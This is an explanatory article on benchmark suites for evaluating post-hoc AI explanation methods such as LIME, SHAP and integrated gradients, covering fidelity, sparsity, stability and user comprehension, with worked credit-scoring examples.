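# Benchmarks for AI explanations across domains: measuring fidelity, sparsity, stability and user comprehension

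## What is being measured and why it is hard

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output after the fact, without changing the model. Lenders and hospitals use models with thousands or millions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for one person's score from those parameters. A separate method, called an explainer, provides an account instead, often as a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. Different explainers can give conflicting accounts of the same output of the same model. A benchmark suite is an attempt to find out which explainers to believe. It scores a fixed set of explainers on the same datasets and models, using the same metrics.

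Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a rejected loan application as an example of a decision that calls for a local explanation, meaning the reasons for one decision as opposed to the general patterns in a model. Suppose a lender's model combines four warning flags into a risk score:

$$f = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0x_4$$

Each flag is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Let $x_1$ stand for a recent missed payment, $x_2$ for high debt relative to income, $x_3$ for less than a year in the current job, and $x_4$ for having applied by telephone. One applicant has all four flags, scores 0.9, and gets a refusal. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Three explainers give these accounts of the refusal:

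| Explainer | Missed payment ($x_1$) | High debt ($x_2$) | New job ($x_3$) | Telephone ($x_4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

C is a constant explainer, which returns the same row for every applicant, whatever their flags. It is used as a control to check a benchmark suite's metrics. The three explanations would look equally authoritative in a refusal letter, but they would lead the applicant to try to fix quite different things.

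### How the common explainers work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model. LIME first rewrites the input as a list of parts that are either present or absent, such as the words of a document. It switches random subsets of those parts off, records the model's output for each altered copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients are the attributions. Formally, LIME selects the simple model $g$ that minimises

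$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ against the real model $f$, weighted by closeness to the input ($\pi_x$), and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any explanation with more than $K$ words, so $K$ caps its length.

The original LIME paper describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples carry little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that random sampling leaves LIME's explanations statistically uncertain. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes many that replace random sampling with more controlled methods.

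SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are features and the payout is the model's output. The share of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ joins a set $S$ of other features, averaged over all such sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

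$N$ is the full set of $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the output (local accuracy), absent features get zero (missingness), and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before (consistency).

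Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets grows exponentially. Four features have 16 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. SHAP therefore gives exact values for small numbers of features and approximations for large ones (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*). Kernel SHAP, the approximation for arbitrary models, combines Shapley values with a LIME-style linear fit (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022). The usual software for it draws subsets at random when there are too many to enumerate. Tree SHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, needs no random draws.

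Plain gradients work on differentiable models, chiefly neural networks. The attribution of a feature is the derivative of the output with respect to it, the rate at which the score moves under a very small change. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulate those derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input $x$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula:

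$$\text{IntGrad}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Several proofs identify integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies a list of reasonable axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the path from baseline to input in advance. The user also has to choose the baseline. Neither gradient method is random, so of these explainers only LIME and the sampling form of Kernel SHAP can return different numbers when rerun with the same settings.

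### No answer key

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions with known labels, but explanations of real models have no such labels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, observes that writing these labels would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning.

Even when the model's formula is fully known, "importance" has no single definition. For example, a second lender's score is 1 if an applicant has either of two flags: $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. One applicant has both flags, and the baseline has neither.

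- The plain gradient for the first flag is $1 - x_2 = 0$, and the second flag also gets 0. With both flags up, a small change to either one alone does nothing.
- Integrated gradients give each flag $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$.
- The Shapley value is also 0.5 each. The first flag to arrive raises the score by 1, the second adds nothing, and each flag arrives first half the time.
- LIME's answer depends on its settings. If the samples cover the four combinations of flags evenly, a wide neighbourhood gives each flag about 0.5, and the figure slides towards 0 as the neighbourhood narrows.

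Both calculations are correct. Zero is the effect of small changes to this applicant's file, and 0.5 is a fair division of the credit between two flags, either of which would have been enough. A benchmark that marks either value wrong reflects a choice about how to define importance, whether or not its builders state that choice.

Checking that the attributions add up to the output seems to need no answer key. Islam and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether this check is enough. The first lender's refusal suggests that it isn't, because A, B and C each add up to 0.9 for this applicant but cannot all be right about the missed payment.

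Agreement with people's views about which features ought to matter is another poor substitute for fidelity, because it measures plausibility. If a model relies on the wrong features, a plausible explanation of it is false. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. No human annotator would have marked them, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The explanation had therefore found a real fault in the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues make the general point that someone who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the explainer or the model has failed.

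### Four properties, many names

A suite that covers several domains can test four properties of an explanation. Fidelity is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. In a faithful explanation of a loan applicant's score, for example, the number given for a missed payment matches how much that payment moved the score. Sparsity is how few features account for most of the explanation, which determines whether a refusal letter lists two reasons or forty. Re-query stability is how closely explanations agree when the lender reruns the same explainer on the same applicant and model. Comprehension is what a person can demonstrably do with the explanation, such as predict the model's score for the next applicant, and not how clear they say it is.

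The literature often conflates re-query stability with perturbation stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, as between two applicants with almost identical files. An explainer with no random step always gives the same explanation for the same input, but it may still produce very different explanations for those two applicants.

Hardly any of these terms has a settled meaning. Nauta and Trienes (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, propose twelve properties of a good explanation, Dembinsky and colleagues propose seven, and Quantus, a software toolkit of metrics, has categories of its own. The same ideas appear in all three under different labels:

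| Property | Nauta and Trienes | Dembinsky and colleagues | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Correctness | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Sparsity | Compactness | Parsimony | Complexity |
| Re-query stability | Consistency | Consistency | none |
| Perturbation stability | Continuity | Continuity | Robustness |

The matches are approximate. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues' definition of fidelity also includes how much of the model's reasoning the explanation captures, which Nauta and Trienes treat separately as "completeness". This completeness is unrelated to the adding-up rule of the same name in integrated gradients.

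"Consistency" is the most ambiguous term. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean getting the same explanation on repetition. In the SHAP paper, it is a rule about how attributions should change when the model changes. Some frameworks use it for agreement between explanations of different models trained on the same data. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define it as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent by this definition, since identical attributions add up to identical outputs. The result does not address repeatability; for explainers that involve chance, they fix one random seed. A reader who sees the claim "SHAP is consistent" therefore needs to check which of the four meanings is intended.

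The metrics themselves are more numerous than the names. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full, and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Those papers contained over 400 metrics, which the reviewers sorted into 41 groups by what each one does. The spread is lopsided:

- Eighteen groups target fidelity directly and three more do so in part. Only two target consistency in the sense of repeatability.
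- The largest group, with 119 papers behind it, compares explanations with annotated or synthetic data that supply a correct answer. The next largest, with 75, perturbs the input under the guidance of the explanation and observes how the model responds.
- The median group rests on five papers, and eight groups rest on a single one.

The reviewers suggest that repeatability has few metrics because it is simple to quantify, and they warn that the number of metrics for a property does not show how well it can be measured. They found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. A fidelity score of 0.7 may therefore be excellent or poor, and often the only way to tell is to compare it with the score of a random or trivial explainer. The review included no benchmarking, so it does not show which of the 41 groups agree with one another in practice.

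### Tests with people and tests without

Comprehension is missing from the table of names because Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed computed metrics, which need no participants, and excluded papers that evaluate explanations only with human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim had considered a wider range of evaluations in 2017. They complained that the field judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted evaluation into three levels.

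Application-grounded evaluation has real users perform the real task. One proposed test for loans is a collection of lending-discrimination cases in which the system's output has to help a lawyer reach a decision. The measure of success is the quality of the user's work, and an important baseline is how well people do with explanations written by other people. Such studies are slow and need scarce experts.

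Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three designs. In a forced choice, participants pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The two simulation tasks have right and wrong answers, whereas a forced choice records a preference and so cannot by itself establish comprehension.

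Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula, such as the number of features with non-zero weight, as a proxy for explanation quality, without involving people. Fidelity, sparsity and re-query stability can all be scored this way. The approach is popular because it is inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the formula, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Praising an explainer for being sparser than others assumes that someone has already shown that sparsity helps, and computed scores do not always agree with human results.

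### How often anyone checks

Much applied work skips all three levels. The review *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) found that 152 of 187 papers (81%) describing their machine-learning applications as explainable never evaluated the explanations. It counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment as an evaluation, including case studies. The 81% figure is widely repeated, often with slight changes. Islam and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the review, cite it as the share of works that do not evaluate the "quantitative quality" of their explanations, which understates the finding.

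The sample consists of open-access application papers from 2016 to 2022, found through the Scopus database, that referred to SHAP or LIME, and one of the two authors did the full-text reading alone. It therefore describes the users of two popular software libraries better than it describes the whole field. Excluding the 49 papers that proposed a new method, 119 of the remaining 138 (86%) applied existing explainers and evaluated nothing, which is slightly worse than the headline figure. No later count using the same criteria has replaced the figure, but in 2026 Dembinsky and colleagues still described evaluation as inconsistent and seldom systematic.

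## Choosing the domains, models and explanation methods

Most applied papers don't evaluate their explanations, so a lender that wants to know which explainer to trust usually has to rely on a benchmark ranking made with other datasets and another model. Whether that ranking holds for the lender depends on the benchmark's application domains, data types, models and explainers, and on the deliberately uninformative explainers it uses as controls.

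### Domain and modality

A domain is an application area, such as credit or medicine, and a modality is a kind of input data, such as tables or images. A benchmark suite can cover many domains but few modalities, or the reverse. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes seven real datasets: three about credit, two about health, one about criminal justice and one about income. All seven are tables, with between 7 and 23 columns. An explanation method that does well on the two health tables may still fail on X-rays.

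*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach with LATEC, a computer vision suite that covers three modalities. These are flat images, 3D volumes and point clouds, which are sets of points in space that trace a surface. The images come from three domains (everyday photographs, retinal scans and aerial views), but the volumes are all medical and the point clouds are faces and household objects. Because volumes and point clouds differ in both modality and domain, the results cannot separate the two effects when an explainer's rank changes between them.

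A benchmark builder can separate the effects of domain and data type by varying one at a time. Tables from credit, medicine and criminal justice would allow a comparison of domains, and medical tables, images and text would allow a comparison of data types. This takes only five groups of datasets, because the medical tables serve both comparisons. Each group needs at least two datasets, so that a quirk of one isn't mistaken for a property of the domain.

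The datasets also have to be hard enough to reveal differences between explainers. German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, appears in many suites. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that all six explainers it tried on this dataset could reach 90% of the model's accuracy with a single feature, so they all received the same score on that measure.

### What the existing suites contain

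OpenXAI is the most developed suite for tabular data. It includes seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset, with a neural network and a logistic regression for each, making 16 models. Its six explainers are LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Agarwal and colleagues count 11 metrics in their abstract and 22 where they describe the software. The metrics cover fidelity, stability under perturbation, and fairness (whether explanations are worse for one demographic group than for another).

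*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) offers metrics for three of the four properties, fidelity, sparsity and stability, on three tabular datasets: COMPAS (criminal records), Adult Income and LendingClub (loans). Its stability metric concerns changes to the input, though, and it includes no user studies. Afful promises a quantitative comparison of the explainers in the introduction but reports no scores.

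LATEC is much larger, with 17 explainers, 20 metrics and nine datasets, each with three model architectures. Its advertised 7,560 combinations count every metric separately. Fourteen of the explainers run on any of the models, and three work only on transformers, networks built around attention weights. Each image or volume dataset has two convolutional networks and one transformer, which gives 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 pairings of explainer and model. Three explainers are not used for point clouds, which leaves 11 + 11 + 14 = 36 pairings for each of those datasets. The six image and volume datasets and three point-cloud datasets therefore have 378 pairings in total, and 378 × 20 = 7,560. Klein and colleagues released 378,000 scores, or 50 per combination.

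*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, also uses only two-dimensional images but covers more of medicine. It compares 11 explainers on three models, using ImageNet's everyday photographs and ten medical datasets that range from CT scans to skin lesions.

For text, *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides eight explainers and three datasets: film reviews, hate speech, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other. Its metrics cover fidelity, complexity and plausibility. In a user study, 20 people rated how usable and satisfying the software was. They did not have to predict a model's output from an explanation, so the study did not test comprehension.

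Quantus and M4 also often appear in lists of benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Quantus, the toolkit of metrics, does not itself benchmark explainers or publish comparisons. Its users must supply their own datasets and models. M4 covers images and text, and Dhaini and colleagues describe it as a test of fidelity that leaves out plausibility and complexity.

| Suite | Source | Data | Fidelity | Sparsity | Re-query stability | Perturbation stability | Comprehension |
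|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Agarwal and colleagues | Tables | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| ExplainBench | Afful | Tables | Metric, no scores | Metric, no scores | No | Metric, no scores | No |
| LATEC | Klein and colleagues | Images, volumes, point clouds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Medical and natural images | Kowsar and colleagues | Images | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| EvalxNLP | Dhaini and colleagues | Text | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

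None of these suites tests all four properties, even within a single domain. The comprehension column is empty because experiments with people are expensive. The re-query column is harder to excuse, since four of the five suites include LIME and checking its repeatability only requires running it again.

The table also has no suite that covers time series or graphs. EvalxNLP handles models that classify text but not those that generate it. Dhaini and colleagues mention Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text generation, but it has no evaluation metrics.

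It is debatable whether one suite should try to fill all these gaps. Klein and colleagues left out language because it has its own explainers and metrics, which they think makes large comparisons across such different modalities infeasible. Dhaini and colleagues similarly complain that general-purpose suites lack metrics suited to text. A workable compromise is to run a few core explainers, such as LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, in every modality and add specialised ones within each. Only results from the core explainers can then support claims about transfer between modalities.

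### Choosing models and explainers

The choice of models limits the choice of explainers. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on any model, whereas gradient methods need a differentiable one. OpenXAI's models are neural networks and logistic regressions, which are both differentiable, so all six of its explainers can run on all of them. But this leaves out ensembles of decision trees, which many organisations use for tabular data. A suite that adds them needs to report results for gradient explainers separately, because it will have tested those explainers on fewer models.

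Benchmark builders also have to decide how good a model must be before its explanations are worth scoring. Kowsar and colleagues kept only models with an AUC of at least 0.80, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They also scored explanations only for images that the model classified correctly. The AUC threshold excludes models that are close to guessing, but the second filter discards cases where an explanation might reveal a mistake, which they acknowledge matter in clinics. Keeping the wrong predictions and reporting them separately would be better.

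An explainer's name often doesn't specify which algorithm was used. "SHAP" means Kernel SHAP in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) and Partition SHAP in EvalxNLP. LATEC includes three methods that approximate Shapley values, and they performed so differently that Klein and colleagues advise against using one to represent the others.

An explainer's settings can also change its explanations. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a model rated a German Credit applicant a bad risk with a certainty of 0.94. Changing only a setting of the explainer produced two SHAP explanations with none of their top three features in common. A suite should therefore score each configuration separately and publish its settings.

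Some explainers do not produce attributions. ExplainBench includes DiCE, which returns altered versions of the input that would have changed the model's decision, such as the same applicant with a higher income. Metrics that rank features by weight cannot be applied to these altered inputs, so explanations of this kind need a separate comparison.

Leaving out an explainer also has consequences. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with expected gradients, a method related to integrated gradients that doesn't require choosing a single baseline. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it.

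### Controls

Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, so a benchmark suite needs uninformative explainers for comparison. A random explainer, which assigns new weights every time, and a constant explainer, which always assigns the same weights, reveal different faults in a metric.

With the first lender's four flags, explainer C always gives the telephone application as the only reason. Its answer stays the same when the lender reruns it or slightly alters the applicant's file, so it scores perfectly on sparsity and both kinds of stability. Only fidelity and comprehension tests can detect the problem. An explainer that picks a flag at random gives the same top feature on two runs a quarter of the time, and picks the missed payment a quarter of the time. These rates are the chance baselines for re-query stability and a simple fidelity test, respectively.

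A constant explainer that is harder to beat gives everyone the model's average feature importances. For the first lender, it might always give the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which are right for an applicant with all four flags but wrong for one who has never missed a payment. If LIME does no better than this control, its individual explanations add nothing beyond a single table of importances for the whole model.

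*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an experiment in which analysts reviewed transactions with the help of three explainers. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, while the most common feature for TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, appeared in 45.3%. The model may have relied on that feature almost every time, or LIME's explanations may have barely depended on the individual transaction. A constant control would help distinguish between these possibilities.

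OpenXAI includes a random explainer. Kowsar and colleagues use integrated gradients along randomly chosen paths as their lower bound, which is a weaker control because it still draws on the model's gradients. Klein and colleagues left out synthetic baselines because they aimed to compare explainers with each other, not to establish whether any is faithful. None of the suites in the table lists a constant explainer.

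### Whether rankings transfer

The evidence that rankings of explanation methods transfer is strongest within one modality. Klein and colleagues found that rankings changed little between datasets or architectures of the same modality, provided the data were not too different. They note two exceptions, the CAM family, which builds coarse heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps, and LRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers and needs different rules for transformers.

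The rankings changed a good deal between modalities. LIME's median rank for fidelity was 16th of 17 on images, 9th of 17 on volumes and 6th of 14 on point clouds. The rank on volumes is probably too high, because three of the 11 fidelity metrics put all 17 explainers in the same order, which is largely the order in which the paper lists them. This looks like tied scores sorted by position. Without those three metrics, LIME's median rank on volumes falls to between 12th and 13th. Even expected gradients, the overall favourite, had a median fidelity rank of only 9th of 14 on point clouds.

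Kowsar and colleagues reached a less comforting conclusion about images alone. Their best explainer overall was different for each model:

- **ResNet-50**, a convolutional network: SmoothGrad.
- **ViT-Base**, a transformer: Grad-CAM, the best-known member of the CAM family.
- **CLIP**, a transformer trained to match images with captions: occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records how far the model's confidence drops.

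ViT-Base and this version of CLIP share the same architecture, so the way a model was trained also seems to matter.

Naming the winners exaggerates or hides how much the rest of the ranking changed. Spearman's rank correlation is more informative: it is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The published average ranks give these values:

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
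|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, all datasets | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP, all datasets | 0.58 |
| ViT-Base and CLIP, all datasets | 0.42 |
| Photographs and CT scans, on ResNet-50 | −0.41 |
| Photographs and CT scans, on ViT-Base | 0.20 |
| Photographs and CT scans, on CLIP | −0.38 |

These figures are rough. The overall ranks for ViT-Base and CLIP run up to 12 even though there are only 11 explainers, which suggests an error in the paper's table.

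The two studies disagree less about the effect of architecture than their summaries imply. In Kowsar and colleagues' study, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but next to last on ViT-Base, just ahead of the random-path control. Removing SmoothGrad raises the correlation between the two models' rankings from 0.35 to 0.67, and LATEC's rankings do not include it. Kowsar and colleagues also single out Grad-CAM, which belongs to the family that Klein and colleagues had already named as an exception.

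The results for CT scans are harder to reconcile with LATEC. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best explainer for photographs and the worst for CT. The control, which is meant to be a lower bound, came last on photographs with all three models, as it should. But on CT scans it beat both Grad-CAM and occlusion on ResNet-50, and five of the ten real explainers on CLIP. This suggests that the metrics don't separate good explainers from bad ones very well on CT scans, so the CT ranking may be mostly noise rather than evidence of a real reversal.

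The number of datasets per domain also affects the overall ranking. Three of the 11 datasets contain CT scans and only one contains ultrasound images, with 156 in its test set. For ResNet-50, weighting every dataset equally reproduces the published order, with plain gradients second. They drop to fourth if the six imaging domains are weighted equally instead.

For tables, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) ranks four methods by the quality of the predictors built from their explanations. SHAP came first and LIME last on real datasets. In LATEC's image results, however, Kernel SHAP and LIME both rank near the bottom for fidelity. LIME can still beat SHAP on some properties of tabular explanations. In the German Credit results from *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, which compares six explainers, LIME was the most stable and the SHAP variants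 were the most consistent.

A ranking of explanation methods from another modality is therefore a poor guide. The lender can reasonably use a ranking from the same modality to draw up a shortlist, but it still has to test those methods on its own model.

### What makes domains hard to compare

**The number of features** changes what a score means. Suppose a metric asks how many of the model's five most important features an explainer finds. With $d$ features in total, a random explainer finds an expected share of $5/d$. That is 71% for the 7 features of COMPAS and 22% for the 23 features of HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit. A score of 80% on COMPAS is thus only slightly better than chance. The random control allows a correction:

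$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On COMPAS, 80% becomes 0.30. On HELOC it becomes 0.74.

**What counts as one feature** depends partly on how the builder prepares the data. Most models need numerical inputs, so categories such as "rents", "owns" and "lives rent-free" usually each get their own column of zeros and ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that this expands German Credit from 20 features to 60. The score expected by chance on the top-five test then falls from 25% to 8%, even though the information about the applicant is the same.

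The expansion can also change which feature appears most important. If the three housing columns each get an attribution of 0.02 and income gets 0.05, income ranks first. Summing the housing columns gives 0.06, which puts housing first. The summed ranking is closer to how an applicant thinks about housing, so a suite that tests comprehension should group the columns before scoring.

On images, the gradient methods in LATEC assign a value to each pixel, while LIME and Kernel SHAP work on groups of pixels. Klein and colleagues found that the performance of LIME and Kernel SHAP depended strongly on how well the groups suited the image, and that tuning the groups took a lot of time. A low score for LIME on images may therefore be due as much to the grouping as to LIME itself.

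**Correlated features** cause trouble because many explainers change one feature while leaving the others alone. In a credit table this can create a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for such a person is of little interest. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are two methods for plotting a feature's effect. Partial dependence averages the model's output over all such combinations, plausible or not. Accumulated local effects avoid the implausible ones by making only small changes within narrow ranges of the feature. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found no clear winner between them on real tables. The paper attributes this to real tables containing both correlations and interactions between features, because accumulated local effects handle correlations better but interactions worse, and the two differences offset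 each other. A suite with a different mix of datasets could have produced a clear winner, so builders should report how strongly the features in each dataset are correlated.

Users differ between domains even when the data look alike. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, a fraud analyst has to clear a queue of transactions, and a doctor may know more about the case than the model does. *How can I choose an explainer?* tested three explainers with transaction analysts. LIME seemed to improve agreement among the analysts, and the other two did not. This result may not hold for loan applicants. Experience also matters within a single group. People who knew less about language processing rated EvalxNLP higher on most criteria than those who knew more. To represent credit as a domain, the suite therefore needs a credit dataset and has to specify who will read the explanation and what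 they need to do with it.

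## Fidelity tests where the right answer is known

A lender with a shortlist of explainers still has to find out which of them describes its model accurately. The most direct test of fidelity is to compare each explanation with the correct one. Real models have no such answer key, so benchmark builders construct cases that do. They have three ways to obtain this ground-truth explanation, or key:

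- Plant the answer in the data. The builder generates artificial applicants whose outcomes depend only on chosen features, and trains a model on them.
- Build the model by hand. The builder sets the weights of a small network directly, so its calculation holds no secrets.
- Intervene on the inputs. The builder changes one part of an input and records how far the trained model's output moves.

### Scoring an explanation against the key

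Most scores compare the order of the features and ignore the exact attributions. Top-$k$ feature agreement is the share of the key's $k$ most important features that also appear in the explanation's top $k$:

$$FA_k = \frac{|T_k(e) \cap T_k(g)|}{k}$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $g$ is the key, and $T_k$ picks out the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. Spearman's rank correlation covers the whole order. If there are no ties among the $n$ features, it is

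$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks.

For the refused applicant with all four flags, explainer A's account (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0) is correct and can serve as the answer key. Explainer B swaps the scores of the missed payment and the new job. Its feature agreement is 0 at $k=1$, 0.5 at $k=2$ and 1 at $k=3$, so it looks useless or perfect depending on the cutoff. The rank correlation with the key is 0.2 for B and −0.77 for the constant explainer C.

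Agarwal and colleagues include four more measures in OpenXAI. Rank agreement counts a top-$k$ feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it is in both lists and pushes the output in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that appear in the same order. B scores 1/3 on rank agreement at $k=3$ and 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement.

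Agarwal and colleagues average the top-$k$ scores over many cutoffs to avoid picking one. The paper describes averaging over every possible $k$, but the published numbers fit an average over cutoffs up to about a quarter of the features. On HELOC, the home-equity dataset with 23 columns, a random explainer would average about 0.52 over all cutoffs and 0.15 over cutoffs 1 to 6. OpenXAI's random explainer scored 0.149. New results are comparable with the published ones only if they use the same range.

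### Planting the answer in the data

OpenXAI includes a data generator called SynthGauss. With the published settings it works like this:

1. Place ten cluster centres in a space of 20 features. Each centre has the value 6 on one feature and 0 on the others.
2. Draw points around each centre from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and no correlation between features.
3. Give each cluster a mask of zeros and ones. Each feature has a 25% chance of a one, so about five features matter in each cluster.
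4. Give each cluster a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature.
5. Label each point by applying a function such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, to the weighted sum of the unmasked features.

The mask gives the right answer for every point in its cluster, so different features can matter for different groups, as they might for first-time and repeat borrowers.

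The generator is a response to an objection that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), a paper on explaining graph neural networks. An explainer is supposed to describe the model, which may not use the features planted in the data as the correct answer. In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can rely on C and D and still be accurate, in which case an explainer that correctly reports C and D is marked wrong. The same could happen if a lender plants missed payments as the cause of default in a dataset that also records late fees, because the model could rely on the fees instead.

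SynthGauss removes the correlated substitutes. Agarwal and colleagues then prove by contradiction that the most accurate possible model must rank the features in each cluster as the key does. If it ranked them differently in some cluster, another model with the key's ranking would be more accurate.

The theorem applies only to that ideal model. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *XAI-Units* that it guarantees nothing about the imperfect models that training produces. On SynthGauss data, for example, OpenXAI's neural network is 90.3% accurate and its logistic regression 81.8%.

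The clusters also cause a problem, because a model has to recognise which cluster a point belongs to before it can apply the right weights. Points in the first cluster can be recognised by a first feature close to 6, but there is a 75% chance that the mask marks that feature as irrelevant. Changing the feature slightly makes little difference to the output, while setting it to 0 hides the point's cluster and could change the output a lot. The mask is therefore a reasonable answer key for explainers based on small changes, but a doubtful one for explainers that remove features.

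Agarwal and colleagues report OpenXAI's ground-truth scores only for logistic regressions, and they score explanations against the model's coefficients rather than the masks. This holds even for the SynthGauss data, where the gradients scored 1.000. A logistic regression has one set of coefficients for all ten clusters, so its gradients could not have matched ten different masks perfectly.

### Why SHAP scores 0.291 on HELOC

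The choice of coefficients as the key has a large effect on the ranking of explainers. These are the rank correlations that Agarwal and colleagues published for logistic regressions:

| Dataset | Plain gradients | LIME | SHAP | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.002 |
| Adult Income | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 | 0.003 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
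| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| SynthGauss | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.008 |

SHAP's scores on two of the three credit datasets are no better than guessing, even though logistic regression is one of the simplest models, but they are misleading at face value because the test's answer key is a ranking that gradients always reproduce. A logistic regression computes a probability $p$ from the weighted sum $b + \sum w_i x_i$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to feature $i$ is $p(1-p)w_i$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so gradients rank the features exactly as the coefficients do, which matches the key and gives them a score of 1.000.

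For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value measured against the average applicant is

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's mean. This is the coefficient multiplied by how unusual the applicant is on that feature.

Suppose 10% of the first lender's applicants have missed a payment, 40% have high debt, 30% have a new job and 50% applied by telephone. A new applicant has high debt and a new job but has never missed a payment.

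| Feature | Coefficient | This applicant | Mean | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| High debt | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| New job | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Telephone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

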